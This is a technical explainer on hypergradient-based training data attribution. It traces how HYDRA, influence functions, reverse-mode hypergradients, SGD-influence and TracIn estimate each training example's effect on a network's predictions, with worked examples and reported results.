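# Hypergradient-based data relevance analysis: tracing a network's predictions to its training examples

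## Background: what it means to explain a prediction by its training data

Hypergradient-based data relevance analysis explains a neural network's predictions by the examples in its training data. For each training example, it estimates how much better or worse a given prediction would have been without that example. The estimate comes from a derivative taken through the whole course of training. The name comes from *HYDRA* (2021), by Chen, Li and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

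Chen and colleagues take one example from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their network classified a 6 from the test set as a 5, with a confidence of 0.78. One training image was labeled 5 but looked very much like a 6. It had a large harmful score for this test image, and they suggested that it may have caused the error.

The suspicion is natural, but it is not obvious what it means. The network has 61,706 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and training set them all together using 50,000 images, so no parameter comes from any one image alone.

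Many other methods explain a trained network's output by identifying the pixels that mattered most, or the units and layers that respond to them. An explanation by training data describes how the network came to have such units and responses.

### Leave-one-out retraining

Most researchers in the field have settled on a counterfactual meaning of "caused by". In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask what would happen if the training example had not been there. "Caused by" could also mean only that the training image resembles the test image. The two images do resemble each other here, but we can't infer anything about training from that, since the network may have learned little from the training image.

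The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining. We train the network on all the training examples, then again without one of them, and record its loss on the test example each time. The loss is a number that is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The effect of the deleted example is the second loss minus the first. If the loss went up, the example was helping. We would expect the loss to go down for the ambiguous 5 and the misclassified 6.

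Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace leave-one-out retraining to work on regression by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. The method has the advantage of assuming nothing about the model, but measuring every example in a training set of n requires training n + 1 models. Chen and colleagues trained a tiny network on MNIST for 20 epochs, or passes through the training images, so leave-one-out retraining for all 50,000 images would take a million epochs. For their CIFAR-10 network, also tiny, it would take six million, with 40,000 training images (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 150 epochs per model. To check their own estimates against retraining on a convolutional network, Koh and Liang cut MNIST to a tenth of its size and the network to 2,616 parameters, because repeated retraining would otherwise have taken too much computation.

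The effect of one image in 50,000 can also easily disappear in the random variation between training runs. Each run starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks, with different losses on the same test example. Averaging over many runs helps, but slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

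One can also fix the starting values and the order of the data, so that only the data itself varies. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that this shows how a particular network would have turned out on different data, while averaging shows how the training procedure would behave. Why this network misclassified this 6 is a question about the particular network, and a derivative through one recorded training run concerns that network too.

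Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list three further choices in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*: the behaviour to be explained, the change made to the training data, and the process that turns the changed data into a changed network. They tested these choices on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the counterfactual results accurately, and found that each choice could change which training examples ranked highest. For example, replacing the loss with the raw score for a class gave a significantly different ranking. Two methods may therefore disagree without either being wrong. Here the behaviour is the loss on test examples, the change is the removal of a training example, and the process is the original training run with only that change.

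### What happens in training

Write w for the parameters of the network and ℓ for its loss on one example. In classification ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training tries to make the average loss over the N training examples small. The gradient g is the vector of derivatives of that average with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a step the other way:

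w_t = w_{t−1} − η_t g_{t−1}

In this formula, t is the step number and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all N examples at each step is wasteful, so stochastic gradient descent uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of B examples. With the batches of 64 that Chen and colleagues used, the MNIST run takes roughly 15,600 updates, and each image is used in 20 of them.

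Two additions to this rule are common enough to matter. With momentum, the step follows a running total of past gradients:

v_t = p v_{t−1} + g_{t−1}

w_t = w_{t−1} − η_t v_t

The constant p lies between 0 and 1. At the usual value of 0.9, a gradient's weight falls to about a third of its original value after ten steps. Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. This adds λw to the gradient, so plain gradient descent multiplies every parameter by 1 − η_t λ at each step, in addition to applying the update from the examples.

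The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. If the parameters w shift by a small vector d, the gradient changes by about Hd. For the small MNIST network, the full matrix would have 3.8 billion entries. The product Hd can be computed without forming H, using a couple of extra gradient computations, but the total computation becomes large if this must be repeated for every training example at every step.

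Researchers mostly compare estimated effects with measured ones using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank in its list and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the two lists have the same order, near 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A method that gets the order right scores 1 even if every magnitude is wrong.

### Removal as a derivative

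Retraining is expensive because removal is all or nothing: an example is in the data or it is not. The way round this is to give each example a dial. Chen and colleagues write the training loss as

L_train(w) = Σ_i (1/N + ε_i) ℓ_i(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ℓ_i is the loss on training example i. The factor 1/N + ε_i is the data weight of the example. With every ε_i at zero this is ordinary training. With ε_i = −1/N the data weight is zero and the example has gone, while the others keep the weight 1/N that they had.

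The same method works for mini-batches. Whenever example i appears in a batch, we add (N ε_i / B) ℓ_i to the batch's average loss. Setting ε_i = −1/N cancels the example's own contribution of ℓ_i / B. The counterfactual run therefore uses the same batches in the same order, with example i removed and not replaced.

Let L_test be the average loss of the finished network on the test set. If everything else about training stays fixed, L_test depends on ε_i: turn the dial, run the training, and read off the result. Leave-one-out retraining evaluates this function at −1/N. A first-order Taylor expansion uses its slope at zero instead, and assumes that the function is close to a straight line in between. The estimated change is the slope times the distance, and Chen and colleagues call it the contribution of training example i:

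C(i) = −(1/N) dL_test/dε_i, at ε_i = 0

For a single test example j one puts the loss on that example in place of the average:

C(i, j) = −(1/N) dℓ_j/dε_i, at ε_i = 0

The derivative is a hypergradient, the derivative of a final loss with respect to something set before training. Papers from 2025 and 2026 also call it a metagradient.

A positive contribution means that removing the training example would raise the test loss, so the example helps, and a negative one means that the example does harm. For the ambiguous 5 and the misclassified 6, C(i, j) was −0.31. The network gave the label 5 a probability of 0.78, which leaves at most 0.22 for the correct label and means a cross-entropy loss of at least 1.51. Removing the ambiguous 5 would lower that loss by an estimated 0.31, which multiplies the probability of the correct label by about 1.36, to at most 0.30, so the network would very probably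 still have answered 5. On this estimate, the ambiguous image made the error worse, but it is doubtful that the image alone caused it.

Papers differ on the sign of the score. From here on, positive means helpful, whatever sign the original paper uses. Hammoudeh and Lowd follow the same convention. Koh and Liang define their score as the effect of giving an example more weight, so a helpful example, which lowers the loss, gets a negative score. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise take the derivative without the minus sign. They also scale the weights differently, as does *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). In both, a weight of 1 stands for the real run and 0 for removal. This weight is 1 + N ε_i in the notation used here, so C(i) is minus the derivative with respect to it. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives its formula only "up to sign and dataset-size conventions".

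### The easy factor and the hard one

The data weight of a training example does not appear in the test loss. It affects the test loss only by way of the final parameters, w_T, where T is the number of training steps. The chain rule therefore splits the hypergradient in two:

dL_test/dε_i = (∂L_test/∂w_T) · (dw_T/dε_i)

The first factor is the test gradient, which measures how the test loss responds to a small change in each final parameter. Any deep learning library can compute it exactly in one backward pass. The second factor is the parameter sensitivity, which measures how the final parameters respond to a small change in the data weight. Each training example has its own sensitivity vector, with one entry per parameter.

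Both factors can be calculated by hand in a small example. Suppose the "network" is a single number w, the training examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from w. Training to the minimum gives the mean, w = 4. For a test example of 3, the loss is 0.5 and the test gradient is 4 − 3 = 1. The parameter sensitivity for the training example 10 is 10 − 4 = 6, so the estimated change in test loss from removing it is −(1/5) × 1 × 6 = −1.2. Retraining without the 10 gives w = 2.5 and a test loss of 0.125, a fall of 0.375. The estimate has the right sign but is impossibly large, since a loss of 0.5 cannot fall by 1.2 without becoming negative.

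The error comes from the size of the step. If we copy each of the five numbers ten thousand times, so that N = 50,000, and remove a single 10, the estimate and the truth agree to within a hundredth of one per cent. In this sense, as Chen and colleagues say, the estimate becomes exact as N grows. But if we remove all ten thousand copies of the 10 and add up their contributions, the error is as large as before. A correct slope also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In the clothing experiment of Li and colleagues, removing examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings even when both results were exact.

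In this example, finding the parameter sensitivity took one subtraction because the mean has a formula. A deep network's parameters have no such formula and come only from the run of updates that produced them. Suppose the data weight of the ambiguous 5 increases slightly. The first batch containing the image then moves the parameters to a slightly different place. Every later gradient, including those for other images, is computed at the shifted parameters, and the Hessian gives the size of the resulting change. Momentum carries the altered step into later steps, and weight decay shrinks the shift slightly. When the image appears again in the next epoch, it adds a new shift to what remains of the old one. In the MNIST run, the image's data weight affects 20 updates directly and nearly all the rest indirectly.

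Influence functions, the method of Koh and Liang, avoid this history by assuming that training ended at a minimum of the loss. At a minimum, the shape of the loss around the final parameters is enough to determine the sensitivity. The alternative is to follow the shift through the run step by step, which people had already learned to do to tune the settings of the training procedure.

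## Before 2019: hypergradients for tuning, influence functions for explaining

Hyperparameters are the settings of a training procedure, such as the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Training does not adjust them, so someone has to choose them beforehand, usually by trying several values and comparing the finished networks on validation data, which are examples held back from training. Each run yields a single number, the validation loss, so the search quickly gets harder as the number of hyperparameters grows. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, put the practical limit of the best search methods at 10 to 20 hyperparameters. A hypergradient contains one number for each hyperparameter, and that number's sign shows which way to move the hyperparameter.

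### Tuning as a two-level problem

Tuning contains one optimization inside another. If s stands for the hyperparameters, the problem is to

choose s to minimize L_val(w\*(s)), where w\*(s) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, s)

The inner optimization is ordinary training, and the outer one is the choice of settings. The setting s can be a data weight or the strength of weight decay. If s is a data weight and the test loss replaces L_val, the derivative of the outer loss is the hypergradient defined earlier. The difficult factor is again the sensitivity of the trained parameters, dw\*/ds.

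Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, obtained this factor by implicit differentiation. At a minimum the gradient g of the training loss is zero. If s changes slightly, the parameters move to a new minimum, where the gradient is zero again. The direct effect of s on the gradient and the effect of the movement must therefore cancel:

H dw\*/ds + ∂g/∂s = 0, so dw\*/ds = −H⁻¹ ∂g/∂s

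Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H. Everything on the right-hand side is evaluated at the final parameters, so we don't need a record of the training run, and it doesn't matter which optimizer found the minimum. But the derivation holds only if training stopped at a minimum.

Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, ran into this problem with models that label or clean up an image by minimizing an energy function, whose weights take the place of the hyperparameters. Finding the minimum and applying H⁻¹ to high accuracy was slow, but loose tolerances could make the derivative badly wrong. Domke tried tolerances from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁸ on a small problem, and 10⁻⁴ was the loosest that did not lead to poor solutions. In a denoising experiment with the implicit method, adding filters to the model sometimes worsened the fit to the training images, which he attributed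 to imperfect convergence.

He solved this by fixing the number of steps and differentiating the steps themselves. This gives the exact derivative of an incomplete optimization, however far it stops from the minimum. Pedregosa (2016), in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*, instead accepted inexact hypergradients so he could update the hyperparameters before training had converged, and gave conditions under which this works.

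### Forward and reverse accumulation

There are two ways to differentiate through the steps, and Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, set out both for any optimizer that works by repeated smooth updates. For plain gradient descent, let z_t be the sensitivity dw_t/ds after step t. Differentiating the update rule gives

z_t = A_t z_{t−1} + B_t

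A_t = I − η_t H_{t−1}, B_t = −η_t ∂g_{t−1}/∂s

where I is the identity matrix. B_t is the direct effect of the hyperparameter on step t. A_t carries over the shift from earlier steps, altered by the curvature of the training loss. If s is the data weight ε_i and each step uses all the data, ∂g/∂s is simply the gradient of the loss on example i. With mini-batches it is N/B times that gradient when the example is in the batch, and zero otherwise.

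Forward accumulation starts from z_0 = 0 because the initial parameters do not depend on s. It updates z alongside w at every training step, then multiplies z_T by the test gradient.

Reverse accumulation waits until training has finished. It starts from the test gradient, a_T, and works backwards with a_{t−1} = a_t A_t. The vector a_t measures how the final loss would respond to a small push on the parameters just after step t. Multiplying each a_t by B_t and adding up the products gives the hypergradient. Both methods compute the same sum,

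dL_test/ds = Σ_t a_T A_T A_{T−1} ⋯ A_{t+1} B_t

but forward accumulation multiplies from the right and reverse accumulation from the left.

The one-number "network" with training examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is small enough to work through by hand, both forward and backward. Suppose it starts at w = 0 and takes three steps with a learning rate of 0.5, to 2, 3 and 3.5. The Hessian is 1, so every A_t is 0.5 and each step halves any earlier shift. The direct effects B_t of the 10's data weight are 5, 4 and 3.5. Going forward, the sensitivity is 5 after the first step, 0.5 × 5 + 4 = 6.5 after the second and 0.5 × 6.5 + 3.5 = 6.75 after the third. The test example is 3, so the test gradient is 0.5 and the hypergradient is 0.5 × 6.75 = 3.375. Going backward, a_t is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 5 is also 3.375. The implicit formula, applied at 3.5 as if training had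 finished there, gives a sensitivity of 6.5 instead of 6.75.

The numbers 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 are the same for every training example. For the training example 1, the direct effects are 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and these three backward numbers give a hypergradient of −0.5625. So one backward pass gives the hypergradient for every data weight, but only for one test loss. Forward accumulation needs a separate vector for every data weight, with one entry per parameter, but it can then handle any new test example with one dot product per training example.

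With one data weight for each training example, this difference becomes very large. For the MNIST run of Chen and colleagues, an exact calculation, leaving aside the extra vectors for momentum, would need roughly the following:

| | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-vector products | 780 million, for any number of test losses | 15,600 for each test loss |
| Numbers to keep in memory | 3.1 billion | 0.96 billion, if one stores the whole trajectory |

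Reverse accumulation is faster than forward accumulation when there are fewer test losses than training examples. Franceschi and colleagues timed both methods on networks with 199,210 weights, trained on MNIST for 1,000 steps. The time for forward accumulation grew in proportion to the number of example weights, while the time for reverse accumulation hardly changed.

Forward accumulation is better when there are few hyperparameters and many parameters. Franceschi and colleagues used it to tune three hyperparameters of a speech recognition network with over 15 million parameters, adjusting them during training. The network reached 61.97% accuracy in 164 minutes, while a random search reached 60.36% in 300 minutes. Reverse accumulation would have needed far more memory because it stores the training trajectory.

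### Recovering the trajectory

Reverse accumulation needs the parameters at every step, in reverse order. Maclaurin and colleagues found a way to avoid storing them, by running the optimizer itself backwards. With momentum, the final state consists of w_T and the running total v_T, and together they determine the previous state:

w_{t−1} = w_t + η_t v_t

v_{t−1} = (v_t − g_{t−1}) / p

The gradient g_{t−1} comes from evaluating the same mini-batch at the recovered w_{t−1}.

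In exact arithmetic this retraces the whole run. On a real computer, each division by p = 0.9 magnifies the rounding errors by a ninth, so after 100 steps they are about 38,000 times larger and the reversed run ends up far from where training began. Maclaurin and colleagues point out that the problem is inherent in optimization, which is supposed to lead from many starting points to the same minimum and so has to discard information about where it started.

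They therefore stored only the information each step discards. They kept the parameters and the running totals as whole numbers and saved the remainders from the multiplication by p, which take up about 0.15 bits per number per step at p = 0.9. This reduced the memory by a factor of 200, which would shrink the stored trajectory of the small MNIST run from 3.9 gigabytes, at four bytes per number, to about 20 megabytes.

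A more common solution is checkpointing, which stores the parameters at only some of the steps and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. Domke had already noted that storage then needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, which means about 14 copies of the parameters for 15,600 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues still thought checkpointing was too demanding for large networks. That now looks too pessimistic, because REPLAY, an algorithm from 2025, has used it to differentiate whole training runs.

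Even an exact hypergradient can be useless when training is chaotic. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps at many different learning rates and plotted the final loss. The curve was smooth at low rates, but at high rates training became chaotic, and the derivative at a point did not predict the curve's shape even a moderate distance away. They dealt with this partly by starting from small learning rates and stopping when the hypergradients began to grow. Removing a training example also changes its weight by a fixed amount, so a derivative with respect to that weight could fail in the same way.

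### Training data as a hyperparameter

Maclaurin and colleagues observed that the training data is also an input to the training procedure, so we can differentiate with respect to it. To demonstrate this, they started with ten blank images, labeled 0 to 9, and used hypergradients to adjust every pixel until a network trained on the ten images did well on 10,000 validation images. This produced a set of artificial digits.

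Franceschi and colleagues used data weights in a way closer to how Chen and colleagues later would. They took 5,000 MNIST images for training, gave half of them wrong labels, and kept another 5,000 with correct labels for validation. Each training image got a weight between 0 and 1, with a limit on the sum of the weights. They computed the hypergradients for the weights by reverse accumulation, and repeated updates drove many of the weights to zero. They discarded those images and trained a simple linear classifier on the rest together with the validation images. It reached about 90.1% accuracy on the test set, compared with 87.74% when all the mislabeled images were kept and 90.46% when all of them were removed. The procedure identified the mislabeled images well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of discarded images that were mislabeled with the share of mislabeled images that were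 discarded, was 0.91 to 0.92.

They used the hypergradients only to improve the weights. If an image ended up with a weight of zero, the classifier did better without it, on average over the validation set and in combination with all the other changes. To explain a single prediction, we need the derivative for that prediction, at the weights the network actually had in training.

### Influence functions

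The 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning in Sydney included both this work and Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions. Neither paper cites the other, although the formula Koh and Liang used is a case of implicit differentiation.

They took it from statistics. Cook and Weisberg had used influence functions in 1980 to find the observations that most affect a linear regression, in datasets with as few as 24 observations. Suppose that ŵ minimizes the training loss, and write ∇ℓ_i for the gradient of the loss on example i. If example i gets a little extra weight ε_i, the minimum moves to ŵ + d, where the new gradient must be zero. The old part of the gradient has changed from zero to about Hd, and the new part is about ε_i ∇ℓ_i(ŵ). Setting their sum to zero gives d = −ε_i H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(ŵ), and so

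dw/dε_i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(ŵ)

Multiplying by the gradient for test example j and by −1/N turns this into an estimate of the contribution:

C(i, j) ≈ (1/N) ∇ℓ_j(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(ŵ)

Without H⁻¹, this would be a dot product of two gradients, which is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the test example. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because a single example can move the parameters further there without raising the loss on the others much. Koh and Liang demonstrated the effect with a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7 when they left out H⁻¹, but many turned out to be harmful when they included it.

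The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that it is strictly convex. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, and Koh and Liang also need the loss to curve upward in every direction there so that H has an inverse. A deep network usually meets none of these conditions fully. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a loss without second derivatives everywhere, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they rounded off the corner slightly for the calculation, without retraining the classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

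### Avoiding the inverse

The number of operations needed to invert the Hessian directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. But the formula uses only the product of H⁻¹ with the test gradient, v. We can compute this vector once per test example, then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. As in reverse accumulation, most of the computation grows with the number of test losses.

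Koh and Liang had two ways of finding H⁻¹v, both using only Hessian-vector products. The first, the conjugate gradient method, finds H⁻¹v as the vector x that minimizes ½xᵀHx − vᵀx. It approaches this minimum in a series of steps, each using one Hessian-vector product. An exact answer takes as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The drawback is that every step goes through all the training data.

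Their other method is to start with x_0 = v and repeat

x_k = v + (I − H) x_{k−1}

If H is the single number 0.5 and v is 1, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1/0.5. To reduce the computation in each round, Koh and Liang replaced H with the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example, and averaged several repetitions to reduce the noise. They also had to scale the loss down if the curvature was too large, since otherwise the series can diverge.

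We would get the same recursion by applying reverse accumulation to a run of gradient descent in which the parameters stayed at their final values. In this sense, an influence function is the hypergradient of that imaginary run. In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) later studied how the two approaches are related and tuned millions of hyperparameters with approximate inverse Hessians.

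Neither method is safe if the loss curves downward in some direction. In that case, Koh and Liang added a small constant to the diagonal of H, which has the same effect as extra weight decay. This step, called damping, raises the curvature in every direction by that constant, so it works only if the constant is larger than the steepest downward curvature. Damping also changes the answer, especially in the flat directions, which H⁻¹ weights most heavily.

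### How well the estimates held up

Koh and Liang checked the estimates against retraining, first on a linear classifier of all ten MNIST digits with 55,000 training images. For one misclassified test image, they retrained without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The sampling method was accurate with ten repetitions of 5,000 rounds, a total of 50,000, which is fewer than the number of training images.

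Their small convolutional network was the harder test. It had not converged after 500,000 updates, and its Hessian had directions of downward curvature, so they used a damping constant of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated effects, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes, which compares values rather than ranks, was 0.86. This is a good result for a network that violates the method's assumptions, though later studies found influence functions unreliable in deeper networks. It is also little evidence of accuracy for the thousands of images with smaller effects, which are harder to rank correctly.

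The method did well at finding the cause of an error that Koh and Liang had deliberately introduced. They trained a linear classifier to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the classifier misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient.

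Koh and Liang also used influence functions to repair labels. They took 4,147 emails from the Enron1 collection and flipped the "spam" or "not spam" label on a random tenth of them. To choose which emails to check first when a person can inspect only some of them, they ranked each email by the estimated rise in its own loss if it were removed from training. An email with a wrong label tends to score high, because little else in the data supports its label. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking the emails in this order found the errors and restored accuracy sooner than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

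Both applications used linear classifiers, whose training loss has a single minimum. Only the convolutional network had a loss that could have several. For that network, Koh and Liang removed an image and continued training from the final parameters for another 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. This is a fair test of how the network settles near its old minimum, but training continued this way is unlikely to find a different one.

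Chen and colleagues based their objection on this possibility. Without the example, small early shifts may add up until training ends at another minimum with a drastically different test loss. The gradients and Hessian at the original minimum contain no information about this other minimum. A derivative through the training run would not capture a jump to another minimum either, because it is still a slope at ε_i = 0, but it would include how early shifts grow or fade before training ends.

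## 2019–2020: following the training run, with and without second derivatives

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, differentiated through the training run to estimate how individual training examples had affected a network. They wanted to help people clean a dataset without knowing much about its subject. Such people can't easily guess which examples do harm, but they can check a short list of suspect examples and remove the ones that don't belong. Influence functions could produce this list only for a model trained to the minimum of its loss. In practice, people often stop training earlier, when validation error is lowest, and the gradient of the training loss is usually not zero at that point.

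### Leaving an example out of a recorded run

Suppose we have a record of a training run, and again imagine a second run with the same starting values and batches but without example i. Hara and colleagues call the difference between the two runs' parameters the SGD-influence of example i. Later papers, including *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), use the name for the estimate of the example's effect, as we do here.

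Let d_t be the parameters of the imagined run minus those of the real run after step t. The two runs are identical until example i first appears, at step s. There the real run subtracts (η_s/B) ∇ℓ_i(w_{s−1}) as part of its update and the imagined run does not, so

d_s = (η_s/B) ∇ℓ_i(w_{s−1})

As in forward accumulation, each later update t multiplies the shift by about I − η_t H_{t−1}, where H_{t−1} is now the Hessian of the loss on that update's batch. If the example does not appear again, the estimated change in the loss on test example j is

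∇ℓ_j(w_T)ᵀ (I − η_T H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_s) (η_s/B) ∇ℓ_i(w_{s−1})

The product is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of example i, scaled by η_s/B, is the contribution to the update that the imagined run leaves out. Each factor I − ηH then carries the resulting shift in the parameters through one later update. If the loss has curvature h along the shift, the factor multiplies the shift by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 2, this is 0.9, and after 100 updates the shift has almost vanished. A shift in a flat direction does not change. Where the loss curves downward, the shift grows. A curvature of −0.02 adds only 0.1% per update, but over 5,000 updates this makes the shift about 150 times larger. Finally, the test gradient converts the shift remaining at the end of training into a change in test loss.

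An example that appears in 20 updates contributes 20 such terms, and Hara and colleagues add them up. For stochastic gradient descent without momentum, the sum is exactly the contribution C(i, j) defined earlier.

Each term on its own also estimates the step-specific leave-one-out effect, which is the change in test loss if we drop the example from one update and keep it in all the others. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) emphasizes that the same example can have quite different effects early and late in training. Influence functions cannot show this because they use only the final parameters. Adding the terms is correct to first order, but it leaves out how the omissions interact when the example is missing from all 20 updates.

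### The backward pass

Hara and colleagues compute all this by reverse accumulation. During training, they store the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the batch for every update. Once training has finished, they proceed as follows:

1. Set a vector u to the test gradient at the final parameters.
2. Load the last update. For each example in its batch, compute the gradient at the stored parameters, take the dot product with u, multiply by η/B, and add the result to that example's score.
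3. Replace u with u − ηHu, where H is the Hessian of the loss on the same batch.
4. Go to the update before it and repeat steps 2 and 3, back to the start of training.

Taking the dot product of the vector u with the batch gradient, then differentiating the result while treating u as a constant, gives Hu without forming the Hessian H.

One backward pass scores every training example, using one Hessian-vector product per update. This makes the method very efficient for cleaning data, where the only test loss of interest is the average over a validation set. However, the method requires storing the parameters at every update, which would take about 1.6 terabytes for a network of 25 million parameters and 15,600 updates.

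They therefore also tried a shorter version that goes back through only the last epoch. With 50,000 training images and batches of 64, this covers about 780 updates. For a 20-epoch run, it needs a twentieth of the storage of the full version.

### How accurate the estimates were

To check their estimates, Hara and colleagues used sets of only 200 training examples, so that they could rerun the training with each example left out. The data came from Adult (census records), 20 Newsgroups (messages about PC or Mac hardware) and MNIST (only the digits 1 and 7). For each dataset they trained a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers of eight units each, and repeated the experiment 100 times with different random samples.

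They measured the agreement in two ways. Kendall's tau considers every pair of training examples and subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. The Jaccard index compares two sets of 20 examples, the ten most helpful and ten most harmful according to the estimate and according to the truth. It divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one. The averages were:

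| Data and model | Kendall's tau, SGD-influence | Kendall's tau, influence functions | Jaccard index, SGD-influence | Jaccard index, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 Newsgroups, linear | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, linear | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Adult, network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 20 Newsgroups, network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
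| MNIST, network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every case, and its estimates for linear classifiers were close to the truth. It was less accurate for networks. A tau of 0.45 means it put about 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A Jaccard index of 0.25 means its top 20 included 8 of the 20 most important examples. These networks were tiny and trained for only 100 updates.

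The test was also easier than it looks. Hara and colleagues calculated the true values by multiplying the actual difference in parameters by the gradient of the validation loss, instead of measuring the retrained model's validation loss. The results therefore include errors in the estimated parameters, but not errors from treating the validation loss as linear.

### What the error bounds guarantee

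Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the error in the estimated parameters, both for a run in which each example appears once. Only one of the bounds assumes a convex loss, although Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the method itself does. The estimate needs only second derivatives.

The bound for convex losses requires the curvature to lie between two positive numbers, λ and Λ, in every direction and everywhere, and the learning rate to be at most 1/Λ. Write h(a) for the length of the initial shift d_s after it has shrunk by a factor of 1 − ηa at each later step. The error is then at most

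√(2(h(λ)² + h(Λ)²))

This guarantee is weak. One of the paper's lemmas shows that the true shift is never longer than h(λ), so estimating zero for every example would give a smaller maximum error than the bound allows.

The other bound covers losses that are not convex. It assumes that gradients are no longer than G, that curvature is limited by Λ, and that the Hessian changes by at most L times the distance moved. The learning rate is constant and proportional to γ/√T, where γ is a constant and T is the number of steps. The error is then at most

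e^{O(γΛ√T)} γ² T G² L / Λ

If the Hessian is the same everywhere, L is zero and so is the error. Otherwise the bound grows enormously with the length of training. For T = 15,600, an exponent of √T would make the first factor about 10⁵⁴. Actual errors need not be anywhere near that large, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a full training run. Deng and colleagues later found in experiments that errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining updates.

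### Cleaning MNIST and CIFAR-10

The practical test used convolutional networks and much more data, with 50,000 training images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10. Hara and colleagues trained each network for 20 epochs and scored every training image by its effect on the average loss over 10,000 validation images. They then removed the most harmful images, retrained, and measured the error rate on separate test images. They repeated this 30 times with different splits between training and validation images.

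Removing the images lowered the average error rate, and the improvement was statistically significant when 10 to 1,000 images were removed from MNIST or 10 to 100 from CIFAR-10. With 100 images removed, at most 0.25% of the training data, the error rate fell in 25 of the 30 runs on MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. Influence functions also gave some significant improvements, but smaller ones. Removing random images gave no significant improvement, and neither did two methods that look for unusual images without considering their effect on the network. One of these, an autoencoder, tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds. SGD-influence instead found images with confusing shapes or backgrounds, which look less unusual but harm the network's accuracy more.

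The version that covered only the last epoch needs less storage and worked about as well as the full one. But the main experiment favoured it, because Hara and colleagues saved time by repeating the first 19 epochs with all the images and leaving the harmful ones out only in the last. The error rate also fell when they retrained without those images from the start.

### TracIn: adding up what each update did

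The next year, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much simpler method called TracIn. It takes the fall in test loss from the start to the end of training and divides it among the training examples, instead of estimating what would happen without each one.

This is easy if each update uses one example. We measure the loss on test example j before and after every update, and credit the fall to the training example in that update. The credits for all examples then add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. With mini-batches, measuring the loss does not show which examples in the batch deserve the credit, so we need an approximation. For a small step,

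ℓ_j(w_{t−1}) − ℓ_j(w_t) ≈ −∇ℓ_j(w_{t−1}) · (w_t − w_{t−1})

In gradient descent without momentum, the step w_t − w_{t−1} is −η_t/B times the sum of the gradients of the examples in the batch. The right-hand side is therefore a sum with one term for each of them, and adding up the terms for example i over all the updates that used it gives

TracIn(i, j) = Σ_t (η_t/B) ∇ℓ_j(w_{t−1}) · ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1})

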